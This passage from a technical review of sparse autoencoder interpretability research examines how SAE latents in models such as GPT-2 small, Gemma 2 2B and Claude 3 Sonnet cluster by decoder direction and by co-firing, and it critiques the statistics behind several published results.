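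The neighbourhood of an immunology latent had several clusters. Latents about weakened immune systems lay between those about specific diseases, immune responses and organs on one side and those about antibodies and vaccines on the other. A separate cluster was about legal and social immunity, which has little in common with medical immunity except the word. This suggests that shared vocabulary can be enough to bring latents into the same neighbourhood.

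The latents around one for inner conflict did not form clean clusters, but their themes still varied across the map. Latents about balancing trade-offs were near those about opposing principles and legal conflict, and relatively far from those about guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle.

The neighbourhoods also became more detailed as the dictionaries grew. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the number of live latents is a better measure of a dictionary's size.

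| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately | "San Francisco" latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The number of San Francisco latents grew roughly in proportion to the number of live latents. This suggests that wider SAEs divided the topic more finely while keeping its share of the dictionary about the same, though the evidence comes from only one neighbourhood.

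Some new latents did not look like fragments of old ones. The two wider dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The smallest had nothing similar in that neighbourhood, and even its latents closest to the earthquake group seemed unrelated. This suggests, but does not establish, that the earthquake latents add something new. SAE stitching, which moves latents between dictionaries, tests this more directly.

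Whether such a latent appears depends partly on how often its concept occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods by checking whether each dictionary had a latent for the concept and how often the concept's name occurred. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The amount of detail in a neighbourhood therefore depends partly on how often people write about its subject and partly on the SAE's width. Because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, the experiment couldn't determine whether the effect came from concept frequency in the SAEs' training data or in the model's.

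The evidence for the neighbourhoods is less systematic. The cosines were measured, but people judged whether neighbouring latents had related meanings, and a team member chose the regions of interest. The researchers gave no score for how often neighbours across the dictionary share a meaning. Anthropic also has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate how large a cosine to expect by chance.

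The paper has strong causal evidence about individual latents. When the team set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to that latent's direction, but not that they use its closeness to the Alcatraz latent's direction.

### Finding clusters automatically

Running a clustering algorithm in the original space avoids the distortions of a map. HDBSCAN increases the distance at which points count as connected and keeps groups that persist over a wide range of distances. It can also label a point as noise instead of assigning it to a cluster, whereas UMAP gives every point a position on the map.

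The informal post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applies HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine distance. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of latents as noise in every layer of Gemma. The best result was in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where it assigned about 35% of latents to clusters. In that model's last layer, the share labelled as noise could also exceed 90%, depending on the settings.

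Some of the clusters were very clear:

| GPT-2 small layer | Latents in cluster | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Compass directions: 4 for north, 4 for south, 3 for east, 5 for west, 1 for northeast |
| 5 | 5 | Uses of the word "side" |
| 5 | 8 | Days of the week, plus "yesterday" |
| 8 | 11 | Cooking and ingredients |

The common subject of the latents in the cooking cluster was clear when the team labelled them together. Several of the descriptions GPT-4o mini gave when asked about them one at a time mentioned only punctuation, numbers or spatial relationships. The post proposes treating such a cluster as feature splitting in reverse, with a group of latents in a wide dictionary standing in for one latent in a narrower one.

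But these are selected examples. The post doesn't report what fraction of clusters made sense, or how often GPT-4o mini would find a theme in latents chosen at random. A language model asked for a common theme will usually name one. The compass cluster is more convincing because readers can check each latent against a specific word.

The result also depends partly on how HDBSCAN defines a cluster. The team set the minimum size to three in at least some runs, so two nearly identical latents with no other close neighbours would count as noise. They also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results. The models might differ because GPT-2 small's dictionaries are more crowded. Its SAEs have 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, while the Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 in 2,304, or 7 per dimension. If splitting creates many of the clusters, a wider Gemma dictionary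 should have more of them.

Other methods look for latents that share a few dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar decoder directions, then counted the dimensions needed to capture at least 80% of the variation in each group of more than three latents. The median group had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. The Mistral figure is only modest evidence of shared dimensions, because directions that were all equally far apart would already give between 1.25 and 1.5.

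*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters latents by the subspace they share. This can group latents that point in very different directions, such as those on opposite sides of a circle. Clustering around a common centre would tend to separate them.

### Comparing the text around latents

Latents can also be similar in the text that surrounds their activations. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tested whether clustering latents by this text gives the same clusters as using their decoder directions. They used 2,048 of the 24,576 latents in an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small and ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, emails, web addresses and several languages.

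For each latent, the researchers collected the tokens near its stronger activations and made a graph of the 30 most frequent, linking tokens that appeared together at least three times in these stretches of text. To compare graphs, they labelled each token by how often it occurred with the others, averaged the labels with those of linked tokens over three rounds, and compared the resulting distributions. The comparison doesn't depend on which tokens the graphs contain, so two latents can match even if they respond to completely different words. The researchers then divided the latents into ten clusters.

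They did the same with decoder cosines and with simple counts of the nearby tokens. To score the clusters, they labelled each latent by the type of token most common around it, such as symbols or letters. A cluster's purity is the fraction of its latents with its most common label.

| Method | Overall purity | Purity of clusters in which letters dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
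| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0 (no such cluster) |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs and the cosines gave almost entirely different clusters. The adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings was 0.002, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues see the graphs as a complement to decoder directions because only the graphs produced a cluster dominated by letters.

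However, the full graphs improved on cosine's purity of 0.754 by only 0.006, or about 12 of the 2,048 latents. If symbols dominate every cluster, overall purity is just the fraction of latents labelled "symbolic", so a single cluster containing every latent would score the same. This seems to be where cosine's 0.754 comes from, since graphs without links also scored 0.754 and had no cluster in which letters dominated. Simple token counts did much better than either cosine or the full graphs.

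The near-zero agreement is also only weak evidence against the neighbourhoods on maps. Dividing 2,048 latents into ten clusters puts an average of about 200 in each, while the compass cluster has 17. Two methods could find the same small families and still group them into completely different large clusters. The labels are also so coarse that latents for cooking and for compass directions would have the same type.

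### Islands in a mostly unclustered dictionary

A map can show sharp islands even when HDBSCAN labels most latents as noise. If 10% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents formed clusters of eight, there would be about 200 islands and nearly 15,000 latents outside them. The HDBSCAN team also left the noise out of its maps, so those maps show how the clustered latents relate to one another but not how typical they are of the dictionary. A map of the whole dictionary can make an isolated latent look as if it has close neighbours, because UMAP gives even that latent a full-strength link to another.

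Latents that HDBSCAN labels as noise can still be related to other latents. HDBSCAN needs dense groups surrounded by sparser regions, but relatedness can change gradually. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the inner-conflict neighbourhood had recognisable themes without clean boundaries, and the topics of the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge changed gradually from San Francisco to northern California to distant tourist attractions. An algorithm that finds separate clusters could miss much of this structure even if every latent's nearest neighbours made sense.

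The fraction of latents in clusters is therefore a poor measure of how much of a dictionary has meaningful geometry. A better test would take a random sample of latents, compare each one's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour with a random baseline, and have people judge the pairs without knowing which are real neighbours. Wider dictionaries would need separate results, because splitting alone could raise the score by giving each latent more near-copies.

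## Do latents that fire together also point together? A test on Gemma 2 2B

The maps of neighbouring latents depend on people choosing a region and judging whether its labels are related. Li and colleagues tested, without using labels, whether latents across a whole dictionary that fire in the same text also have similar directions. They called this the "brain" scale, and it is the one with the statistical tests. They also searched for much smaller patterns of four latents (the "atom" scale) and measured the overall shape of the dictionary (the "galaxy" scale).

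### Grouping latents by the text they fire on

The main experiment used a publicly available SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 are active on each token. The team grouped the latents in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code, using at most 1,024 tokens from each document.
2. They cut this text into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each block.
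3. For every pair of latents, they computed a measure of co-occurrence, usually the phi coefficient.
4. They divided the latents with spectral clustering, which treats each phi as the strength of a link and looks for a division that cuts few strong links without leaving any group very small.

These steps don't use decoder directions. The team then ran the same clustering algorithm on the cosines between decoder directions, without using any text. If latents that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions, the two clusterings should agree.

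After grouping the latents by phi, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model to find out what each group specialised in. For each block, they noted which group had the largest share of its latents firing, and they compared the results across types of document. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers.

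The groups occupied visibly different regions on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions. All five co-occurrence measures produced a code-and-maths group, but phi gave the best match with the decoder directions.

The two groups were roughly equal in size. Spectral clustering favours balanced groups and returns however many the user requests, so the near-even split doesn't mean that half of the dictionary is about code and maths.

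### Two tests against chance

Li and colleagues first measured how well the phi clusters matched the cosine clusters. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing a latent's group in one clustering reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Two unrelated clusterings usually share a little by accident, so the team used an adjusted version:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI)

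The expected MI is the MI that chance alone would give, and the entropy of a clustering is how uncertain we are about a latent's group before we learn anything about it. AMI is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The team shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters many times, and the real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the average shuffled AMI.

For the second test, they trained a logistic regression classifier, which fits a flat boundary between groups, to predict a latent's phi group from its decoder direction. They used 80% of the latents for training and the other 20% for testing, and averaged the accuracy over the groups so that always guessing the larger group would score no better than chance. Accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with random ones.

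These results show that latents' directions are related to where they fire, but not that the relationship is strong. With 16,000 latents, even a weak relationship is easy to distinguish from chance. In the plots Li and colleagues published, the AMI corresponding to the 954 standard deviations is only about 0.06.

We can work out what such a value means in the simplest case, where both clusterings divide 16,384 latents into equal halves:

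| Latents on which the halves agree | AMI | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.001 | 18 |
| 64% | 0.06 | 920 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 16,000 |

An AMI of 0.06 corresponds to agreement on about 64% of latents, compared with 50% from guessing. The number of standard deviations above chance depends on the measure. If we count the latents on which the halves agree, the result is 36 standard deviations above chance instead of 920. The clusterings did not match closely with more groups either, as the AMI stayed below 0.3 for every number of groups on the plot.

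The classifier did better, with an accuracy of around 80%, but its task was easier. It could search all 2,304 dimensions for whatever separated the phi groups, while the cosine clusters were formed without any information about firing. A classifier can succeed even if latents in the same group are hardly more similar than other latents. Suppose the directions were random except for a shift along one axis, of +0.02 for every latent in one group and −0.02 for every latent in the other. Random directions vary by about 0.02 along any axis, so a classifier that found the shifted axis would be correct about 83% of the time. Yet the average cosine between latents in the same group would rise by only 0.0004.

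Checking individual pairs is a more direct test. For each latent, Li and colleagues found the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed the phi coefficient between the latent and each neighbour, using randomly chosen partners as a baseline. In layer 12, closer neighbours tended to have higher phi coefficients. The pattern was weaker in layer 0, where many latents respond to a single token.

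*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found a similar relationship between two dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. The cosine between two latents correlated strongly with the similarity of their activations, at least among pairs with high cosines. Many of those pairs are probably near-copies of one latent, so we should expect them to fire together.

### What a 256-token block measures

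An average latent in the layer-12 dictionary fires on about one token in 400, but each block has 256 tokens on which it can fire. Two latents can therefore co-occur in many blocks just because both are common in the same kind of document.

Suppose that 20% of blocks are code, and that two latents each fire in 30% of code blocks and 1% of other blocks, independently of each other within each kind of block. They then fire together in 1.8% of all blocks, compared with the 0.46% expected by chance, and their phi is 0.21. The whole correlation arises because both latents fire more often in code.

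Li and colleagues chose blocks of this length to find latents that fire in the same document, not just on the same token. Groups based on such correlations will mostly reflect topic and genre, so it's unsurprising that the clearest division in the Pile was between code and prose.

The block length also limits what we can learn from the groups about the model's computation. Suvorikova and colleagues compared latents by how removing each one changes the model's output. If the later layers act linearly, the similarity between two latents' effects equals how similarly they fire on individual tokens, multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers transform them. Two latents that fire on the same topic but never on the same token would therefore score zero, however similar their directions.

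Broad groups can still be useful for organising a dictionary. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also grouped latents by whether they fired in the same samples of text, but kept only the strongest 1% of links between pairs. Dropping groups of fewer than four latents left 814 clusters for analysing training data. These clusters divide the dictionary much more finely than a split between code and prose, but they are based only on firing, so they don't show whether latents in the same cluster point in similar directions.

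### Where the agreement could come from

The statistics of text could produce this agreement. Karkada and colleagues showed that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and words typical of code share many contexts. A simple model trained on word counts from the same documents would be a better baseline than random directions. If its directions predicted the phi groups equally well, we could conclude little from the result about what the language model itself had learned.

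The SAE's loss is a less likely source, at least in the form that Dorrell studied. Dorrell's conditions link the cosine between two latents to the range of strengths each one takes while the other is inactive. These conditions can rule out many cosines for latents that are active most of the time, but they barely restrict rare ones. For example, if several latents never fire together and each is inactive on at least half of the tokens, any arrangement of their directions can be stable. Most latents in a dictionary with 41 active out of 16,000 are very rare, so the loss allows a wide range of cosines between them.

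However, an SAE can also make latents that fire together point in similar directions by mixing features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and varied the number of latents allowed to be active. Cosines between latents were smallest, on average, when this number matched the true number of active features. When it was too high or too low, latents mixed correlated features and their directions became more alike. Nobody knows the right number for Gemma's layer 12, but repeating Li and colleagues' tests on SAEs with different sparsity would show how much the agreement between firing and direction depends on sparsity.

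### The search for parallelograms

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for a pattern familiar from word embeddings, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors form a parallelogram. If the steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid. For example, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form a trapezoid if the step from country to capital had the same direction in both pairs.

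Composed latents could produce such shapes in a dictionary. Suppose the latents for man, woman, king and queen were each an equal mixture of "male" or "female" with "commoner" or "royal". The steps from man to woman and from king to queen would both be (female − male)/√2, so the four latents would form an exact parallelogram. It would also be a rectangle, because decoder directions all have length one and any parallelogram with its corners on a sphere is a rectangle.

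The team computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions and grouped similar differences with k-means, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one relation. They found mostly noise, perhaps partly because many differences look alike only because they share a latent, just as differences between word vectors can look alike because they share a word.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers examined the model's own activations, instead of latents, on word pairs with known relations. The activations didn't form accurate parallelograms either. In layer 0, the largest component of the differences between paired words mainly reflected word length, which differs much more between "Switzerland" and "Bern" than between "Austria" and "Vienna". The researchers called such influences distractors, but couldn't always tell what they represented.

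To remove them, the team used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions that separate different relations while keeping examples of the same relation close together. The pairs then formed much tighter clusters by relation, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became more accurate. The relations were easier to separate in layer 12 than in layer 0.

But LDA uses the labels to maximise the separation that the plots then show. With fewer examples than dimensions, it can separate even arbitrary groups. Fitting LDA to some word pairs and testing it on others would show whether the relations have consistent directions, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't report a successful search among latents after removing distractors. The paper's abstract lists these "crystals" as structure in SAE dictionaries, but its evidence for them comes from activations.

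### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and measured its spread along each of its main axes. These spreads are the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. If the directions were random, the cloud would be almost equally wide along every axis. Instead, the spread λ along the k-th widest axis roughly followed a power law:

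λₖ ∝ kᵅ

The slope α is negative, and a steeper slope means that the directions are concentrated along fewer axes. The team fitted α to the 100 largest eigenvalues. The table's last column gives the ratio of the variance along the first axis to the variance along the hundredth, as implied by each slope. The value for random directions comes from random matrix theory.

| Directions | Slope | First axis ÷ hundredth |
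|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 latents | −0.24 | 3.0 |
| Layer 12 latents | −0.47 | 8.7 |
| Layer 24 latents | −0.25 | 3.2 |
| Random, same number and dimension | no power law | 1.1 |

The team suggested that middle layers might act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer components. If the model were simply compressing its activations into a few dimensions, we would expect the eigenvalues of the activations to fall quickly too, but they fell much more slowly than those of the latents.

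The covariances of the two clouds weight directions differently. If latents fired independently and the SAE reconstructed activations well, the covariance of the activations would be roughly a sum over latents, with each latent's direction weighted by the variance of that latent's strength. The dictionary's covariance weights every direction equally, including those of latents that almost never fire.

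Feature splitting could therefore make the dictionary's spectrum steeper without any change in the model. Suppose eleven latents with nearly the same direction replace one latent and divide its tokens among them. The activations vary along that direction as much as before, but the dictionary now has eleven directions close to it instead of one. If SAEs split latents mostly along a few axes, the cloud of directions will stretch along those axes.

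A result from Li and colleagues fits this idea. They measured whether each latent in another layer-12 SAE pointed mainly along the activations' most variable axes or their least variable ones, and found that the rarest third leaned further towards the most variable axes. Rare latents barely affect the activations' covariance, but each one counts as much as a common latent in the dictionary. The rare latents could be fragments produced by splitting, or the model could really store many rare features in the same few dimensions.

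Unequal firing should also make the activations' spectrum steep, by concentrating the activations along the directions of a few latents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained their own SAEs on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B and ranked the latents by average squared strength. Over the middle of the ranking, this strength fell with a slope between −1.03 and −1.27, so a small number of latents accounted for much of the activity. This makes it harder to explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the spectrum.

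Peter and Søgaard also measured the spectrum of the decoder directions and found slopes from −0.54 to −0.72. All are steeper than the slope Li and colleagues found in layer 12, even though Li and colleagues found shallow slopes in early layers. Peter and Søgaard used TopK SAEs and Li and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs, and the amount of training also differed. The fits may also have covered different ranges. The smallest eigenvalues drop off abruptly, so including them would make a slope steeper. Until someone fits both kinds of SAE in the same way, it is hard to interpret a slope as a property of a layer.

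Wider dictionaries had slightly shallower slopes in Peter and Søgaard's experiment, the opposite of what we would expect if splitting caused the steepness. But the number of active latents grew with the width, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width.

An SAE's design can affect how its directions spread out. In dictionaries for vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the cosines between directions in standard SAEs clustered tightly around zero. An SAE that chose its latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones had left over, produced many more pairs with cosines away from zero.

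A power law alone is also weak evidence about where structure comes from. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that power-law spectra appear in many neural systems, and often in natural data before any network has processed it. Li and colleagues left the origin of the steeper spectrum in SAE dictionaries to future work.

They also tried to measure how clustered the cloud is, beyond being wider along some axes than others. Among all distributions with a given covariance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most spread out. The team estimated the actual entropy from the distances between latents and their near neighbours, and defined clustering entropy as

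H(Gaussian with the same covariance) − H(latents)

A larger value means a greater departure from a Gaussian, which could come from clusters or another irregularity. The team reports that latents are strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers. By this definition, those layers should have the highest values, but the team also describes their clustering entropy as reduced. The paper's formula for the Gaussian's entropy omits a factor of ½ before the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which would distort the comparison between layers if the code omits it too. The code is public, so other researchers can check which layers are the most clustered.

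## Small groups of latents that fire on the same token

In December 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that are active on the same token, which is a stricter criterion than being active in the same block of 256 tokens. They found small groups of latents that seem to describe a token jointly, so that the combination carries information that no single label does.

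### From counts to groups

For GPT-2 small, the researchers sampled about two million tokens and counted a latent as active only when its strength exceeded 1.5. They then measured how often each pair of latents fired together and compared this with the rate expected by chance. The real rates were more spread out than the expected ones, with many pairs firing together less often than expected and some more often.

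Clarke and colleagues scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity to group them. This stops a latent that fires almost everywhere from having strong links to rare ones, but it doesn't fully correct for chance. Two independent latents score 0.005 if each fires on 1% of tokens and 0.33 if each fires on half. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which is zero when two latents fire together exactly as often as chance predicts.

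The scores define a graph in which many latents have many weak links. The team deleted links below a threshold, chosen so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. This left many latents on their own and the others in groups. In Gemma, the marker that begins every text created so many strong links that the team had to ignore special tokens. A link shows only that two latents tend to fire together, which may be because both depend on a third. Ising models of co-firing are meant to distinguish this case from a direct link.

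To see what a group represents, the researchers collected tokens that activate it and recorded how strongly each of its latents fired on each token. A group of five latents gives five numbers per token. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these numbers vary most, and plotted the tokens along those directions. The plots therefore show how the SAE encodes the tokens, which may differ from how the model represents them.

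### Latents that work in combination

In some groups, which Clarke and colleagues call compositional, each latent supplies part of a description. One group in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has eight latents that cover the days of the week, and seven of them each fire on one day. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space, and the eighth latent fires alongside the day's own latent when there is no space. The eighth latent activates mainly on "Tuesday", so it looks like a second latent for Tuesday unless it is examined together with the rest of the group.

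The months have a similar group, although the latent for May is not in it. In other groups in the same layer, one latent distinguishes "ise" from "ize", "ist" from "ism", or "German" from "Germans".

The PCA plot also arranged the days in order around a ring. If each latent fired on only one day, the seven days would be about equally far apart and no order would stand out. The ring must therefore depend on something more, such as latents firing weakly on neighbouring days.

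Another group, in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, has five latents that fire inside web addresses, mostly on the random-looking characters at the end of social-media links. Four of them are active on different stretches of the string, which resembles tiling, and the fifth responds mainly to lower-case letters. In strings about ten characters long, the PCA plot separated characters by their distance from the start. Together, the latents may therefore specify a position more precisely than any one of them could, though the team has not measured how accurately. Clarke and colleagues point out that a wider SAE might have one latent for each position, in which case the composition would come from the SAE's limited size and not from the model.

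Composition can also be a matter of degree. In layer 12 of Gemma, one group of latents fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active in every case, while others fire on phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The phrase tends to describe a smaller amount, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and a larger amount, such as "almost all of", when it is weaker. A sparser SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active latents instead of about 80, had a similar group with more distinct categories, so the amount of mixing seems to depend partly on the SAE's sparsity.

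### Latents that fire while the meaning is unsettled

Other groups form on words with several uses. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fire mainly on "how". Which latents dominate depends on whether the word appears in a question ("How did you guys meet?"), a statement of degree ("how difficult this issue is") or a statement about manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"). In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", several latents share the activation. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning.

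Similarly, a group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma separates possessives into names ("Fisher's"), general kinds of people ("plaintiffs'") and things ("the square lattice's"). Between these cases, one latent weakens roughly linearly as another strengthens.

But the latents for "some of" and "all of" trade off in the same way, and the team interprets that mixture as an intermediate amount. The distinction between composition and ambiguity therefore depends on how people read the text, not on the firing pattern. People also judge a phrase like "how I train you" after reading all of it, but these latents fire when GPT-2 has processed only the text up to "how". A better test would compare the mixture with the model's predictions for the next word. If the mixture reflects uncertainty between a question and a statement of degree, the model should give some probability both to words like "did" and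 to words like "difficult".

The shape of a group's graph might offer a more objective way to distinguish compositional groups from groups on ambiguous words. Compositional groups tend to have a hub, a latent linked to all the others, which have few links to each other. This makes sense for the weekdays, because a token cannot be both Monday and Tuesday, but either can lack a leading space. Groups on ambiguous words tend to have links between almost every pair, perhaps because any two meanings can be possible at once. The web-address group seems compositional but has no hub. A group's shape can also depend on the threshold, because raising it removes weak links.

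### Groups in wider dictionaries

Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 49,152 latents. In wider dictionaries, fewer pairs of latents fired together more often than expected, and the groups were smaller. The fraction of latents that belonged to a group also fell as width increased, then levelled off. SAEs for Gemma showed similar trends.

One possible reason is that a narrow SAE has to combine general latents. It might represent a red circle with "red" and "circle" latents, while a wider SAE could have a single "red circle" latent. Composition would then become less common as dictionaries grow, but ambiguity might not, because a wider SAE can divide a word into more meanings, several of which may be possible at once. The team left measuring the two trends separately to future work.

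Part of the trend could come from the method. The number of active latents per token levels off at about 30 in GPT-2 small, so the average pair must fire together less often as the dictionary grows. Comparing each pair with its expected rate corrects for this. Groups are also limited to 200 latents, which is 26% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest, so the strength needed for a link can differ between dictionaries. Using the same Jaccard threshold for every width would be fairer.

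### How much a single latent's label misses

Clarke and colleagues concluded that most latents in these groups still make sense individually. Clarke had been less optimistic two months earlier, writing in the talk abstract *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024) that looking at latents independently works for only a subset of the groups. Neither source gives a success rate. The examples come from a search for groups that made sense, and the team found Gemma's groups less interpretable in general.

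Three latents in layer 21 of Gemma all activate strongly on "first", but only one favoured it in a test with equal numbers of each ordinal word. The other two responded about equally to all the ordinals, so labelling all three as duplicate "first" latents would be plausible but misleading.

Some categories seem to need several latents. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from latents and found no simple one-to-one match between latents and categories. A small subset of latents predicted the part of speech about as well as the whole dictionary. However, these latents were chosen because they were useful for prediction, so they need not fire together.

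Grouping by co-occurrence can also miss latents with closely related meanings. A group in layer 0 of Gemma responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". The researchers trained a simple classifier to find a direction for number words in the model's activations. The latent for "one" was closer to that direction than any other latent, but it rarely fired with the group, and the researchers suspect absorption is the reason.

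### Feature families in text embeddings

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for "feature families", in which a general "parent" latent fires with several more specific "child" latents. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and, separately, 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as one vector, so two latents co-occur here if they are active for the same abstract.

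The team built the families in six steps:

1. They kept only latents whose labels allowed a language model to predict accurately when they fire.
2. For each pair, they divided the number of abstracts on which both latents fire by the number on which one of them fires, and dropped values below 0.1.
3. They kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, a structure called a maximum spanning tree.
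4. They pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, which made the more frequent one the parent.
5. They started from each latent with no parent and followed the links to collect its family.
6. They removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families, using three rounds in all, and discarded near-duplicates.

Reordering the co-occurrence table by family places each family in a block along the diagonal. The blocks are mostly empty apart from the parent's row and column, because the children fire with the parent but rarely with each other. The fifth column of the table below compares how often children fire with their parent and with each other, and the last column compares co-occurrence within families and outside them.

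| Abstracts | Dictionary width | Active latents | Latents per family | Parent–child ÷ child–child | Within families ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 6 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 6 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 16 | 5 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 32 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

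A high parent–child ratio does not establish a hierarchy, because a frequent latent fires with any other latent more often by chance. If a parent fires on 10% of abstracts and each child on 1%, all independently, the parent and a child fire together on 0.1% of abstracts and two children on 0.01%. The ratio is then 10, even though the latents are unrelated. The cut-off in step 2 doesn't solve this, since a latent that fires on 15% of abstracts would pass it with almost any other latent. In the widest machine-learning dictionary, children fire together nearly as often as they fire with their parent, so those families are barely hierarchical.

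*Tree SAE* (2026) argues that a parent latent must fire wherever its child does, and that the decoder directions of both latents must help reconstruct the child's concept. The second condition should exclude latents that meet the first only because they fire often.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, added tests of firing strength. On average, a parent should fire at least as strongly as its child, and the two strengths should rise and fall together. In SAEs for images, they found that absorption undermines these relationships. Sometimes the parent stops firing when a child fires, and sometimes it weakens gradually as the child gets stronger. A co-occurrence graph can miss a parent that stops firing completely. This problem is easier to study in toy data with known parent and child features.

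### Acting on a whole group

If a family of latents works as a unit, changing all of them should have an effect that changing one does not. O'Neill and colleagues tested this in a search engine for scientific papers. They raised or lowered latents in a query's embedding, then asked a language model to identify from the new results which topic had changed. The model was about as accurate when a whole family was changed as when a single latent was. Lowering a family worked better than rewriting the query in words, but raising one did not. They suggest that removing a topic requires suppressing all its specific versions, while adding a general topic doesn't require activating every one.

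Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found a larger advantage for groups in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as one asking for China's capital, and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activation strengths across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. The remaining connected groups, or modules, included one for China and one for capital cities.

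The team replaced one module with another by setting the first module's latents to zero and amplifying the second's. Replacing the China module with one for Nigeria changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Also replacing the capital-city module with one for languages changed it to "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer. The single latent in the second row is the one whose removal changed the output most.

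| Task | Change the country or word | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole module | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, single latent | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, whole module | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs, whole module | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Whole modules beat single latents by 10 to 15 percentage points on country facts, but this may not show that different features work together. The residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next, so a China module could contain the same feature repeated across many layers. Changing that feature in many layers might work better than changing it in one. Comparing a module with a set of one China latent per layer would help separate these explanations.

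The correlations are also weak evidence, because the prompts are short. If two latents each fire on only one token in a prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, however differently they behave on other text. The interventions are better evidence that the modules matter. However, the researchers chose the modules partly by hand, in some cases by checking how removing them changed the output.

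Most modules were fairly specific. Removing the country-fact modules left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and removing them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

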